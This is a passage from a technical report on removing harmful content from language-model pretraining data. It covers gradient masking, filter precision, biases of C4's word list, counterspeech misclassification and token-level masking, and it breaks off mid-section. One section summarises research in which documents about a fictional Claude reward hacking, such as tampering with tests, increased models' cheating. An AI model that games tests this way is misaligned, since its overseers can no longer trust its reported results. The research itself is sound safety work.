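|---|---|
| Labelled as forget domain | It updates only the reserved parameters |
| Labelled as retain domain | The reserved parameters are set to zero, and the text updates the others |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | It updates all parameters as usual |

After training, the developers permanently set the reserved parameters to zero. This also removes much of what the model learned from unlabelled text in the forget domain, because once labelled text has concentrated the relevant knowledge in the reserved parameters, unlabelled text on the same subject tends to update them too. Shilov and colleagues checked this by measuring gradients with masking switched off. Text from the forget domain produced much larger relative updates in the reserved parameters than other text. The remaining parameters received updates of similar size from both, so some knowledge could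 still leak into them.

To measure this leakage, the researchers trained ordinary models on the retain data plus increasing amounts of forget-domain text. They then found how much of that text an ordinary model needed to match the masked model's loss on the forget domain:

leakage = (forget-domain tokens an ordinary model needs for the same loss) / (unlabelled forget-domain tokens the masked model saw).

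They trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The model learned about as much Spanish from it as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, a leakage of 0.7%. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. Among models with between 8 million and 64 million parameters, the larger ones had lower leakage. With data filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model trains normally on whatever the filter misses. The filtered models' loss on Spanish dropped quickly when even a small share of the Spanish stories remained in the training data.

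The method made the model somewhat worse at English. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, its final English loss was about the same as the filtered model's after 80% of its training. The test was also favourable to the method, because Spanish is much easier to separate from English than dangerous chemistry is from ordinary chemistry, and the unlabelled text was whole Spanish stories rather than passages inside English ones.

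A second experiment, by Shilov and colleagues, came closer to the problem of mixed-content documents. They trained models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, using one topic label per article. These labels miss passages of biology in articles on subjects such as medicine or chemistry. A weak filter dropped only the biology articles, while a strict one also dropped those on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Selective gradient masking left the model worse at predicting biology text than either filter did, but lost the equivalent of about 5% of training compute. The removal was about as hard to reverse as with strict filtering. Both models needed 92 million tokens of fine-tuning on biology to catch up with an unfiltered model, while the weakly filtered model needed 85 million. These are small models, and a higher loss on biology text doesn't prove that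 a dangerous skill is missing.

The weak filter left the biology in medical and chemical articles, so the model could still learn it. The strict filter removed more of it, but also made the model the worst of the three at predicting text about medicine, chemistry and the environment.

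## What is lost when a mixed document is dropped

Dropping Document A discards 1,900 benign tokens to remove 100 harmful ones, or 19 for each harmful token. The loss across a whole corpus depends on how thinly harmful passages are spread among its documents and how many documents with only a little harmful text the filter drops.

### The cost of catching thinner passages

Suppose a filter drops a set of documents, where document i has nᵢ tokens and a share fᵢ of them are harmful. Then

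precision = Σᵢ fᵢnᵢ / Σᵢ nᵢ, with both sums running over the dropped documents.

A document filter's token-level precision is the average harmful share of the documents it drops, weighted by document length. The filter discards (1 − precision)/precision benign tokens for each harmful token it removes. Dropping a document that is half harmful discards one benign token per harmful token, and dropping one that is 1% harmful discards 99.

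Lowering the threshold brings in documents with smaller harmful shares, so each further gain in recall costs more than the last. Take an invented corpus of 100 million tokens, of which 2 million are harmful. One million tokens are in documents that are 80% harmful, 2 million in documents that are 20% harmful, 8 million in documents that are 5% harmful and 40 million in documents that are 1% harmful. The remaining documents are harmless. If the filter knew every document's harmful share exactly, the results would be these:

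| Lowest harmful share at which a document is dropped | Tokens removed | Precision | Recall | Benign tokens lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 million | 80% | 40% | 0.2 million |
| 20% | 3 million | 40% | 60% | 1.8 million |
| 5% | 11 million | 15% | 80% | 9.4 million |
| 1% | 51 million | 4% | 100% | 49 million |

Each step down the table removes another 400,000 harmful tokens. The first step also removes 1.6 million benign tokens, the second removes 7.6 million, and the last removes 39.6 million. A real classifier removes even more benign tokens because it also drops some harmless documents by mistake.

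Text on the filtered subject is often spread thinly across many documents, at least when the subject is broad. Only about 23% of the educational web pages that Rathi and Radford used contained no medical tokens, so a filter that dropped every document with any medical content would have discarded more than three quarters of them. Their document classifier flagged 18% of the documents, but only about half of the text in those was medical. Dropping them therefore also removed benign text amounting to about 9% of the corpus, assuming they were of average length.

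### What C4's word list removed

The best-documented case of overremoval is C4, a corpus that Google researchers built from the April 2019 Common Crawl archive to train the T5 model. The researchers dropped every document that contained any word on a public list of obscene and offensive terms, originally compiled to keep them out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the corpus without this step and compared the two versions in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*.

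| | Without the word list | With the word list | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 395 million | 365 million | 8% |
| Tokens | 198 billion | 156 billion | 21% |

The list removed a much larger share of tokens than of documents because the dropped documents were longer. They averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the documents that stayed. One would expect this from a rule that drops a page for a single word.

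Dodge and colleagues sorted a random sample of 100,000 dropped documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary to see what they were about. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Other clusters covered science, medicine and health, or law and politics. The remaining 69% of documents weren't all harmless, because the list also targets slurs and the clusters show only what a page is about.

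Mentions of sexual orientation were more closely associated with removal than mentions of race or ethnicity. The researchers read a sample of 50 dropped documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or relationships. Most of this small sample was therefore the kind of material the list was meant to remove.

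The differences between dialects were larger. The researchers estimated which variety of English each document was closest to, using a statistical model trained on 60 million tweets with known locations and US census data. The word list removed 42% of documents in African American English, 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English and 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Documents in African American English were already rare, and their share of the corpus fell from roughly 0.1% to 0.07%. A model trained on tweets may misjudge web pages, and a document's dialect doesn't establish who wrote it.

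### Which people filters remove

Stranisci and Hardmeier tested seven filters on five samples of about 103,000 documents each from Common Crawl's August 2024 archive. They found people's names in the text, looked them up in a database of 10.8 million people built from Wikidata, and counted how many mentions each filter removed. They use "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and for minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

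| Filter | Unit it judged | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | Sentence | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| HateBase word list | Sentence | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective classifier | Sentence | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText classifier | Sentence | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check classifier | Sentence | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
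| Quality, compared with Wikipedia | Document | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality, compared with Reddit-linked pages | Document | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

With all five harm filters, a group of women lost the largest share of its mentions, though with Perspective the difference is negligible. The two quality filters removed more mentions of men. Pornography probably explains part of the harm filters' gap. "Pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions these filters removed, although it wasn't among the five most common occupations for Western women in the full samples. A developer may well want to remove such pages, but doing so also leaves the model with less text about women.

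C4's developers used the same Shutterstock list. The list removed between 1.6% and 4.2% of mentions when it was used to filter single sentences, and 21% of tokens when C4 used it to filter whole documents. The two figures come from different crawls and count different things, so granularity may not explain the whole difference. However, the rates for the other harm filters in the table would also rise if they removed the whole page for each flagged sentence.

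In a follow-up study, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) collected 72,659 sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. From the same documents they also collected 257,210 sentences that none of the filters had flagged, more than three for each flagged one. Dropping the documents would have discarded all of these as well.

They also asked two linguistics students whether they would remove 500 of the sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged, including a sentence about how doctors examine warts, which the toxicity classifier built for Dolma had flagged. This percentage isn't an error rate for filters in general, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which automated systems disagreed and asked only two students.

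The same study reports that the Shutterstock list flagged 76.8% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. These rates cover only sentences that some filter had already flagged, so they don't give the share of all mentions that the list would remove.

### Why neighbouring fields lose the most

Most of the benign text that a knowledge filter removes comes from subjects close to the forget domain. Harmful passages and ordinary text about related subjects often appear on the same page. If the forget domain is medicine, for example, an article on how viruses enter cells is likely to include a paragraph on symptoms or treatment. A filter with a low threshold will therefore drop many biology pages that contain some medicine. It will also drop others by mistake, because biologists and doctors use much of the same vocabulary.

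The definition of the forget domain can make this worse. Rathi and Radford counted virology, immunology and medical genetics as medicine, but not public health, epidemiology or non-medical genetics. Authors don't keep to such boundaries. A page on the epidemiology of measles, for instance, will usually describe the disease. A document filter has to put the whole page on one side or the other. (A finer filter faces the same boundary inside the page, and even token filtering slightly lowered their models' scores in biology.)

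A filter can remove a small share of a corpus's benign text overall but a large share of the benign text on one subject. Suppose biology makes up 2% of the benign text, and a filter drops 30% of that biology text but only 1% of the other benign text. The corpus loses only about 1.6% of its benign text overall.

### When the waste costs little

Discarding benign tokens matters only if it makes the model worse, which may not happen when the filter has a narrow target. Text useful for building biological weapons is rare, so even an imprecise filter for it can leave nearly all of the corpus in place. O'Brien and colleagues dropped only 0.94% of pretraining documents with a classifier threshold of 0.5. If those documents were of average length, the corpus would have lost less than 1% of its benign text, even if 95% of the tokens dropped were benign.

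Their more aggressive filters also did little measurable damage to general capabilities. Dropping every document that the word list flagged removed 8.42% of the pretraining data, but the model's average score on four general benchmarks fell only from 56.1% to 55.5%. Models trained with the three other filter combinations they tested all scored slightly above the unfiltered model. Chen and colleagues also preserved general capabilities when they filtered out weapons text.

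One reason is that developers can replace what they drop. O'Brien and colleagues trained every model on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models lost particular documents but got just as much training. They filled the gaps partly with documents that the word list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the amount of scientific text about the same. They also repeated a small amount of text. The web is also highly repetitive. If a filter drops a page that explains how cells divide, thousands of other pages still explain it.

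This defence of document-level filtering is strong when the dropped text contains general knowledge and the filter has a narrow target. But it assumes the developer has good substitutes for that text. Suppose a model needs 5 trillion tokens and a filter drops 8% of the available text. A developer with 10 trillion good tokens still has 9.2 trillion. One who starts with 5.2 trillion has about 4.8 trillion left, and must repeat documents, accept worse ones or train for less time. Rathi and Radford expect filter precision to matter most when data are limited. Dolma's developers rejected their stricter toxicity cut-off because it would have left them with too little text.

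Some kinds of text are scarce even when text in general is plentiful. Adding more ordinary web pages doesn't replace the African American English that C4's word list removed, because almost none of those pages are in that dialect. The same is true of small languages, specialised research fields, and some of the criticism and reporting that quotes harmful material.

### What standard benchmarks miss

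Most general benchmarks test widely repeated knowledge and average results over many subjects, so they are bad at detecting a loss concentrated in a few subjects. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, covers 57 subjects. If the subjects counted equally and a filter lowered a model's accuracy by 10 points in four of them, the overall score would fall by only 0.7 points.

O'Brien and colleagues anticipated this and scored high-school and college biology separately from the 53 subjects outside biology. But they left virology and medical genetics out of both groups because the questions overlapped too much with the knowledge they wanted to remove. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it means neither score covers legitimate virology, which is probably among the subjects that filtering damages most. School and college questions also test facts that appear on many pages. A filter is more likely to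 erase a fact that appears on only a few specialist pages, which these exams would seldom cover.

Small losses are also hard to distinguish from chance. One of the filtered models scored seven points higher than the unfiltered model on LAMBADA, which tests how well a model predicts the last word of a passage. Removing text about dangerous biology is unlikely to have caused so large a gain. Random differences between training runs or the substituted documents are more plausible causes, and variation of that size could easily hide a real loss of a point or two. O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much data may affect models in ways that standard benchmarks don't cover.

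These benchmarks are also mostly in standard English, so they are a poor measure of how well a model handles other dialects. Dodge and colleagues predict that filtering like C4's will make models perform poorly on text by and about minorities, but they didn't train models to test this. A more direct check is to set aside benign text from each field or dialect that a filter affects, and compare how well models trained on filtered and unfiltered data predict it. Rathi and Radford did this for biology, using research papers from which they had removed the medical passages.

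## Harmful material quoted in criticism, reporting and analysis

The 1,900 benign tokens in Document A are unrelated to the harmful passage beside them, so a model learns much the same from them if the passage is removed. But the 540 benign tokens in Document B are about the hateful statement that the article quotes. Removing the quotation leaves criticism of a statement that is no longer there, and removing the criticism instead leaves only the hateful statement.

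### Use and mention

Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. Someone who writes that bananas are yellow uses the word "bananas", while someone who writes that "bananas" has seven letters mentions it. Quoting someone is also a form of mention, because the writer attributes the words to that person without asserting them. Document A's writer uses hateful words if the abuse is sincere, whereas Document B's writer only mentions them.

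Critics often have to mention what they oppose. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) studied counterspeech, meaning replies that challenge hateful or false statements. They point out that journalists, researchers, teachers, lawyers and people describing their own experiences also need to repeat harmful words. The two students who reviewed sentences for Stranisci and colleagues wanted to keep 16 as first-person testimony.

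Punctuation doesn't reliably show whether a writer is quoting a harmful claim or endorsing it. Online writers often leave out quotation marks, and many replies repeat a claim within their own sentences. For instance, a reply that traces an antisemitic stereotype to the Middle Ages has to state the stereotype, and a classifier must use the rest of the sentence to detect that the writer rejects it.

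### How often classifiers flag counterspeech

Gligorić and colleagues assembled 1,826 pairs of a hateful or false statement and a reply to it. Experts wrote the replies to hate speech. The replies to misinformation were either real social media posts or answers by recruited participants. On average, the longest run of words that a reply shared with the original statement was 3.4 words long.

The researchers then used several classifiers to label each text as hateful or not. A good classifier would flag the original statements but not the replies.

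| Classifier | Replies wrongly flagged as hateful | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| Toxigen HateBERT | 24.4% | 77.8% |
| Perspective, identity attack score | 21.1% | 33.3% |
| Perspective, toxicity score | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| RoBERTa hate speech | 17.8% | 26.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |

Toxigen and Perspective, two widely used tools, wrongly flagged between a fifth and a quarter of the replies. Toxigen did no better than chance, since it flagged 24.4% of the replies and only 22.2% of the hateful statements. The margins of error are up to 10 percentage points either way, so the ranking of classifiers with similar scores is unreliable.

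In a separate test, the researchers asked the language models directly whether a text used or mentioned harmful language. GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20.0% of the replies to hate speech and 23.4% of the replies to misinformation. Across both kinds of reply combined, it wrongly flagged 15.8% of those it mistook for use, compared with 4.5% of those it correctly recognised as mention. Confusing mention with use may have caused the wrong flags, but some replies could also be harder to interpret in every respect.

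GPT-4 wrongly flagged 25.0% of misinformation replies that contained quotation marks and 9.8% of those that didn't. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people quote word for word when the language is especially severe, which would mean that the text most clearly marked as mention also contains the worst words. The models made fewer mistakes when a reply disagreed bluntly, with words such as "lies" or "misleading", than when it disagreed subtly. A calm, analytical article like Document B may therefore be harder to classify than an angry one.

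GPT-4 did considerably better when the researchers gave it a definition of use and mention, some examples, and a request to reason step by step. It then wrongly flagged only 1.6% of the replies to hate speech and still caught 77.6% of the hateful statements, down from 80.0%.

### Newer measurements

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 is several generations old, and *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) reports that Perspective has been deprecated and that platforms are replacing it with language models. But the problem persisted in later tests. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) used five million queries to test moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind Perspective. All five flagged too much counterspeech and missed too much implicit hate, which conveys contempt without slurs.

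*Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (Yadav and Bhardwaj, 2026) presents a stricter test in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English written in the Latin alphabet. The test includes 72 pairs of sentences in which one sentence applies a slur to a woman and the other condemns the same slur. A classifier gets credit for a pair only if it labels both sentences correctly. With the slurs hidden, the best of five simple classifiers got 82% of the pairs right. When the test also included other kinds of misogynistic and harmless sentences, the most accurate classifier correctly labelled only 68% of the condemnations.

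A frontier language model got every pair right, but it had helped write the test, so its score is an upper bound. It also marked two of the sentence patterns as borderline because they report a slur without condemning it. Yadav and Bhardwaj count such sentences as use, but a journalist could write them about an abusive incident, so the boundary is unclear even in a test designed to isolate it.

The distinction between using and mentioning a word doesn't settle every case, because members of a group can use a reclaimed slur affectionately without being abusive. Chance and Chang tested nine systems on 300 posts that members of the affected groups had labelled as reclaimed or derogatory. Agreement with the majority label ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. WildGuard, a tool for screening chatbot conversations, flagged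 every reclaimed post. Chance and Chang also told ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, that reclaimed language was allowed. Its average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so much of the apparent improvement came from a general drop in scores.

The language models in that audit, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are also old by late 2026, and current ones probably do better. But a developer who filters trillions of tokens can rarely afford to run a frontier model on all of them. Developers usually have a large model label a sample and train a small classifier on those labels, so the small classifier has to learn the distinction too.

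### Pages about harm and pages that promote it

In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) tried this approach on web pages, sorting them into three classes. The scheme covers hate and violence, ideological harm such as conspiracy theories, sexual content, illegal activities and self-harm. Safe pages have nothing to do with these harms. Topical pages discuss a harm to inform, report or criticise, and toxic pages promote it or help people carry it out. For example, a history of riots is topical, while a page that endorses terrorism is toxic.

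The researchers wrote detailed instructions for GPT-4o and used it to label a million pages from each of Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, an open corpus of filtered web text.

| Corpus | All topical pages | All toxic pages | Topical, hate and violence | Toxic, hate and violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 3.44% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| C4 | 6.81% | 2.11% | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| FineWeb | 10.63% | 3.9% | 3.5% | 0.3% |

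The filtered corpora contain a larger share of topical pages partly because their quality filters remove many shopping sites, which leaves proportionally more news, health and law. A topical page doesn't necessarily quote anything harmful, so these figures don't give the share of documents like Document B, but they indicate how much text a filter could wrongly remove if it confuses discussing a harm with promoting it.

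For hate and violence, topical pages outnumber toxic ones by about six to one in Common Crawl and twelve to one in FineWeb, so even a fairly accurate filter can remove more topical pages than toxic ones. A million FineWeb pages would include about 35,000 topical pages on hate and violence and 3,000 toxic ones. A filter that caught 80% of the toxic pages and wrongly flagged 10% of the topical ones would remove 2,400 toxic pages and 3,500 topical ones.

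Mendu and colleagues trained HarmFormer, a small classifier with 149 million parameters, on about a quarter of a million of the labelled pages. It can process up to 1,024 tokens at once. Its page-level F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) for toxic content was 0.85 overall and 0.91 for sexual content, but only 0.51 for hate and violence. In that category, 41% of the pages it flagged as toxic weren't, and it missed 56% of the toxic pages. Most of its false alarms were pages that merely reported a hateful or violent incident.

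Some of this confusion probably came from the classifier's training labels. On 491 pages labelled by two experts, GPT-4o with the same instructions reached an F1 of 0.83 for toxic pages overall but only 0.67 for hate and violence, a category where many pages require telling reporting from harmful content. The researchers again attribute the errors to reporting pages. HarmFormer was tested against GPT-4o's labels, so its agreement with people could differ from its test scores.

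### Four ways to treat Document B

Suppose Document B consists of an introduction c, the quotation q and then the criticism r. The log-probability that a model assigns to the article splits into three parts:

log p(c, q, r) = log p(c) + log p(q | c) + log p(r | c, q).

Training on the whole of an article that quotes harmful material and criticizes it teaches the model to produce the introduction, the quotation after the introduction, and the criticism after the quotation. A developer can choose which of these parts to train on.

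| Treatment | What the model trains on | What it learns from the article |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the article | Nothing | Neither the quotation nor the rebuttal |
| Keep the article | log p(c) + log p(q given c) + log p(r given c, q) | To produce the quotation and the reply |
| Remove only the quotation | log p(c) + log p(r given c) | To produce a reply to nothing |
| Mask the quotation | log p(c) + log p(r given c, q) | To produce the reply when it sees the quotation |

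The formula also gives a precise way to distinguish Document B from Document A. In Document A, the text after the harmful passage is about something else, so p(r | c, q) is close to p(r | c), and removing the passage has little effect on how well that text can be predicted. In Document B, the two probabilities can differ greatly because the criticism depends on what the quotation claims.

Dropping the article also removes its rebuttal, which can leave the corpus more one-sided. Some pages that assert the same hateful claim will get past any filter, and the model then trains on the claim without the rebuttal. Keeping the article preserves the rebuttal, but the 60 quoted tokens count toward the training loss like any others.

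Removing the quotation damages some replies more than others. A model learns almost nothing from a sentence such as "That is false, and he knows it" without the claim before it. If many articles have such gaps, the model might learn to deny things unprompted. But one of the replies to misinformation that Gligorić and colleagues collected explains that mRNA vaccines don't interact with genes, which is just as informative without the false claim.

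Loss masking leaves the quotation visible as context but computes no loss on it. This most closely matches what most developers want from an assistant, which should recognise a hateful statement and answer it well without being inclined to write one. Exposure to toxic text may also help a model recognise it. But critics repeat the words they criticise. If the article quotes a statement in full and then rebuts it phrase by phrase, masking the 60 quoted tokens leaves the repeated phrases in the loss. A labeller could mark those too, but that would remove parts of the rebuttal from the loss.

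A finer filter can also make the opposite mistake, removing the criticism and keeping the quotation, because counterspeech is often hostile. In *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers*, Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2026) used Perspective to score the toxicity of comments in 104 Reddit forums devoted to hate. Counterspeech was less toxic than hate speech on average, but 88% more toxic than the other comments in those forums that contained no hate speech. If someone answers a politely worded racist claim with swearing, a span filter might cut the answer and leave the claim. Training on the claim alone would be worse than training on the whole exchange or dropping it. Document-level filtering can't make this mistake if the exchange is a single document, since it keeps or removes the claim and the answer together.

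### Whether disapproval changes what a model learns

A language model predicts each token from the text before it, so the position of the criticism matters. If Document B condemns the statement before quoting it, the model learns that such statements follow condemnation. If the condemnation comes only afterwards, the loss on the quoted tokens is the same as if the author had approved of the statement. The model still learns from the later criticism how people respond to the statement, but this doesn't cancel what it learned from predicting the quotation.

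Even when a document condemns harmful material before quoting it, the condemnation may only partly protect a model trained on that document. The model uses the same parameters to produce text in every context, so some of what it learns from the quotation can carry over to other contexts. Nobody appears to have measured how much carries over by training otherwise identical models on the same hateful statements, with approving text around them for one model and disapproving text for the other.

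*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright et al., 2025) provides the closest evidence. Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task in a way that violates the intent of the request, such as tampering with the tests that check a program. The Anthropic researchers generated two sets of documents about Claude, their company's model. One set described a fictional Claude that always reward hacks when it can, and the other described a Claude that never does. Both sets used words related to reward hacking about equally often, and neither contained examples of it. The researchers continued training several pretrained models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks where cheating could earn a high score.

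| Model | Reward hacking before | After documents in which Claude cheats | After documents in which Claude never cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest in a series of internal models | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude Haiku, pretrained version | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

The documents therefore moved the models' behaviour in opposite directions depending on what they claimed about Claude, even though their vocabulary was similar. Smaller models gave less consistent results. In one, the documents about cheating didn't increase cheating, and in another, the documents about honesty didn't reduce it. The results are preliminary. Further training of the kind that turns a model into an assistant removed the most harmful effects and weakened the rest.

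This supports keeping some text about harmful behaviour. A filter that dropped every document about reward hacking would have removed the set that reduced it along with the set that increased it. The support for keeping quotations is much weaker, because the two sets differed in their claims about Claude's behaviour as well as in the author's attitude. An article that condemns a racist remark usually makes no claim about how AI models behave. Document B also contains the hateful statement itself, whereas Hu and colleagues' documents described cheating without demonstrating it. In that respect they are more like Document B with the quotation removed. The amount of training text was also large, at 92 million tokens for one set and 150 million for the other, with three passes over each.

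The documents about an honest Claude made the largest model cheat less, but they also made it reason about how to maximise its reward in 2.2% of responses, up from 0.5%. Hu and colleagues attribute the increase to documents which argued that following the user's intent is the best way to earn reward. Criticism of a hateful idea could similarly make a model less likely to endorse the idea but more likely to bring it up.

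Framing may also fail to control what a model learns from practice. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether documents could protect against emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. The study trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find flaws. The documents did not protect the model from the misalignment that followed from reward hacking. They expressed approval, so they are a poor stand-in for criticism, but the result is a reason not to rely on a surrounding message to neutralise harmful examples.

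### Quoted recipes and quoted insults

How much the author's attitude matters depends on what makes the quoted text harmful. If a newspaper prints the full instructions for making a nerve agent to argue that a website should never have published them, the instructions still work. A model that learns the steps can repeat them to a user who asks. One article would probably teach the model little, since precise procedures take many exposures to learn, but the newspaper's disapproval does not make those exposures any safer. Nor does an author's disapproval make it safer to quote a home address or password.

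An insult gives readers little new information and does harm mostly when someone sincerely directs it at a person or group. A model that has learned that people find a slur degrading, and declines to use it, is arguably safer than one that has never seen the word and repeats it when a user asks. Quoting an insult can still do harm if the model learns to reproduce it without the criticism, or if thousands of articles repeat the same stereotype. But with insults, the surrounding text can at least affect when and how the model uses the words.

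A model trained on text that quotes and corrects a false claim, such as the claim that vaccines alter DNA, can learn the claim without the correction. But the model needs the correction to answer someone who believes the claim.

Protecting the topical class can therefore be a mistake when the harm lies in the knowledge itself. Mendu and colleagues count tutorials on ethical hacking as topical because their purpose is legitimate. This is sensible for a filter meant to keep a model from promoting crime, but purpose matters little when the filter is meant to keep the model from learning how to break into computers, because a tutorial for security testers can teach the same technique as one for criminals.

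Quoted recipes are also easier to remove without damaging the surrounding text. A news report about a seized bomb manual mostly covers things like the arrest, the charges and the police reaction, which make sense without the manual's instructions. In the notation above, p(r | c, q) is close to p(r | c), so the report behaves like Document A. A filter for dangerous knowledge can mark instructions wherever they appear, whether the author asserts or quotes them. A filter for hateful language can't ignore that difference without damaging rebuttals, and hate is one of the categories in which classifiers are worst at distinguishing assertion from quotation.

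## How an intervention on part of a document works

Developers who know where the harmful passage in Document A starts and ends can treat it differently from the rest of the page. In training, a model normally learns to predict each token and then uses it as context to predict the tokens that follow. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call these the token's target role and context role in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*. Methods that act on part of a document differ mainly in which of these roles they remove from the harmful tokens.

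### One loss for every method

The ordinary loss adds −log p for every token. A more general loss gives each token two weights, wₜ and uₜ, and allows the context to differ from the original text:

L(θ) = − Σₜ [ wₜ log p(xₜ | c₁, …, cₜ₋₁ ; θ) + uₜ log(1 − p(xₜ | c₁, …, cₜ₋₁ ; θ)) ].

Here xₜ is the token the model has to predict, and c₁, …, cₜ₋₁ are the tokens it can use as context. The weight wₜ controls how strongly training raises the probability of xₜ, and uₜ controls how strongly training lowers it. The formula combines Yuan and colleagues' separation of context from targets with the separate loss term for harmful tokens in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025).

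| Method | w in the harmful span | u in the harmful span | Context in the harmful span | w elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 0 | Original tokens | 1 |
| Dropping the document | 0 | 0 | Irrelevant | 0 |
| Loss masking | 0 | 0 | Original tokens | 1 |
| Token removal | 0 | 0 | Placeholder tokens | 1 |
| Unlikelihood loss | 0 | α, a positive constant | Original tokens | 1 |

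Masking is easy to implement because training software keeps the input tokens separate from the labels, which are the tokens to predict. *Explainable Token-level Noise Filtering for LLM Fine-tuning Datasets* (2026) describes the usual method, which replaces a token's label with a default value, often −100, that the software ignores when computing the gradient. Removing a token changes the input as well.

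Span deletion needs no special loss. The developer cuts the harmful span out of the text, joins the two sides and trains on the result as usual.

### Document A under each method

Suppose Document A has 900 benign tokens, then a 100-token harmful passage, then 1,000 more benign tokens. The model learns the same thing from the first 900 tokens under every method except dropping the document, because those tokens come before the passage. The methods differ in how they treat the passage and the 1,000 tokens after it.

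| Method | What the model sees of the passage | Tokens that produce gradients | What it can still learn about the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | All of it | 2,000 | To produce it and to use it as context |
| Dropping the document | Nothing | 0 | Nothing |
| Loss masking | All of it | 1,900 | To use it as context |
| Token removal | 100 placeholders | 1,900 | Its position and length, and anything the benign text reveals |
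| Span deletion | Nothing | 1,900 | Anything the benign text reveals |
| Unlikelihood loss | All of it | 2,000, including 100 that make the passage less likely | To avoid producing it, and to use it as context |

Token removal and span deletion both hide the passage from the model, but only token removal marks the gap with placeholders. After span deletion, token 1,001 directly follows token 900, and the model learns a transition that no author wrote. Later phrases such as "as I said above" may also refer to text that is no longer there. With placeholders, the model can at least learn that text after a gap may not follow from the text before it.

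Yuan and colleagues provide indirect evidence that marking the gap helps. They replaced about a tenth of the tokens in their training text with plausible but wrong words, which made the trained models worse at predicting clean text. Masking the loss on the wrong words undid none of this damage, because the model still used those words to predict what came next. Adding a learned mark that flagged those words as unreliable undid about 40% of it. The experiment didn't test deletion or placeholders, and the wrong words weren't harmful content.

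A developer could also fill the gap with generated text, but a fluent replacement may fit badly with what follows. In another test, Yuan and colleagues had a language model continue a human text for 32 tokens, then switched back to the original. The loss on the first token after the switch rose by 8.7 to 9.6, compared with 6.4 when the 32 tokens were random. The model had no access to the text after the gap, so a rewriting model with access to both sides would probably do better.

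### How a model learns from tokens it never predicts

A language model computes an internal vector hₖ for each token k, and the predictions of later tokens draw on this vector through attention. The loss on a later token therefore depends on hₖ, and part of its gradient passes back through it:

gradient through hₖ = Σₜ wₜ (∂ℓₜ/∂hₖ)(∂hₖ/∂θ), with the sum running over t > k.

Here ℓₜ is the ordinary loss on token t. For a token in Document A's passage, masking sets the weights of the other harmful tokens to zero but leaves 1,000 terms from the benign tokens after the passage. Training then makes hₖ more useful for predicting those benign tokens. As Wang and colleagues point out, the model can therefore learn to represent harmful text without being trained to produce it.

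How much it learns this way depends on how closely the later text is related to the passage. The gradient through the passage is probably small in Document A, where the later text is about something else, and larger in Document B, where the criticism depends on the quotation. If a harmful passage came at the very end of a page, there would be no later tokens to predict, and masking and removal would produce the same gradient. (This assumes that the model can't attend to one document while predicting the next.)

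Token removal replaces each harmful token with the same placeholder, so the loss on later tokens can't train the model to represent the original words. But this also disrupts the context, so the model may lack information it needs to predict the remaining benign text. Rathi and Radford describe the choice as a trade-off between coherent context and complete removal of the harmful tokens.

Removal also creates a mismatch between training and use. Users will enter real harmful text, not placeholders, and the model will have had little training in using such text as context.

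Developers can also use masking to teach a model to respond to a signal without producing it. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), researchers inserted a special marker throughout a training corpus and masked the loss on the marker. Their model was markedly safer than an otherwise identical one trained without the mask, but the researchers don't know why the mask had such a large effect.

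### What unlikelihood loss does

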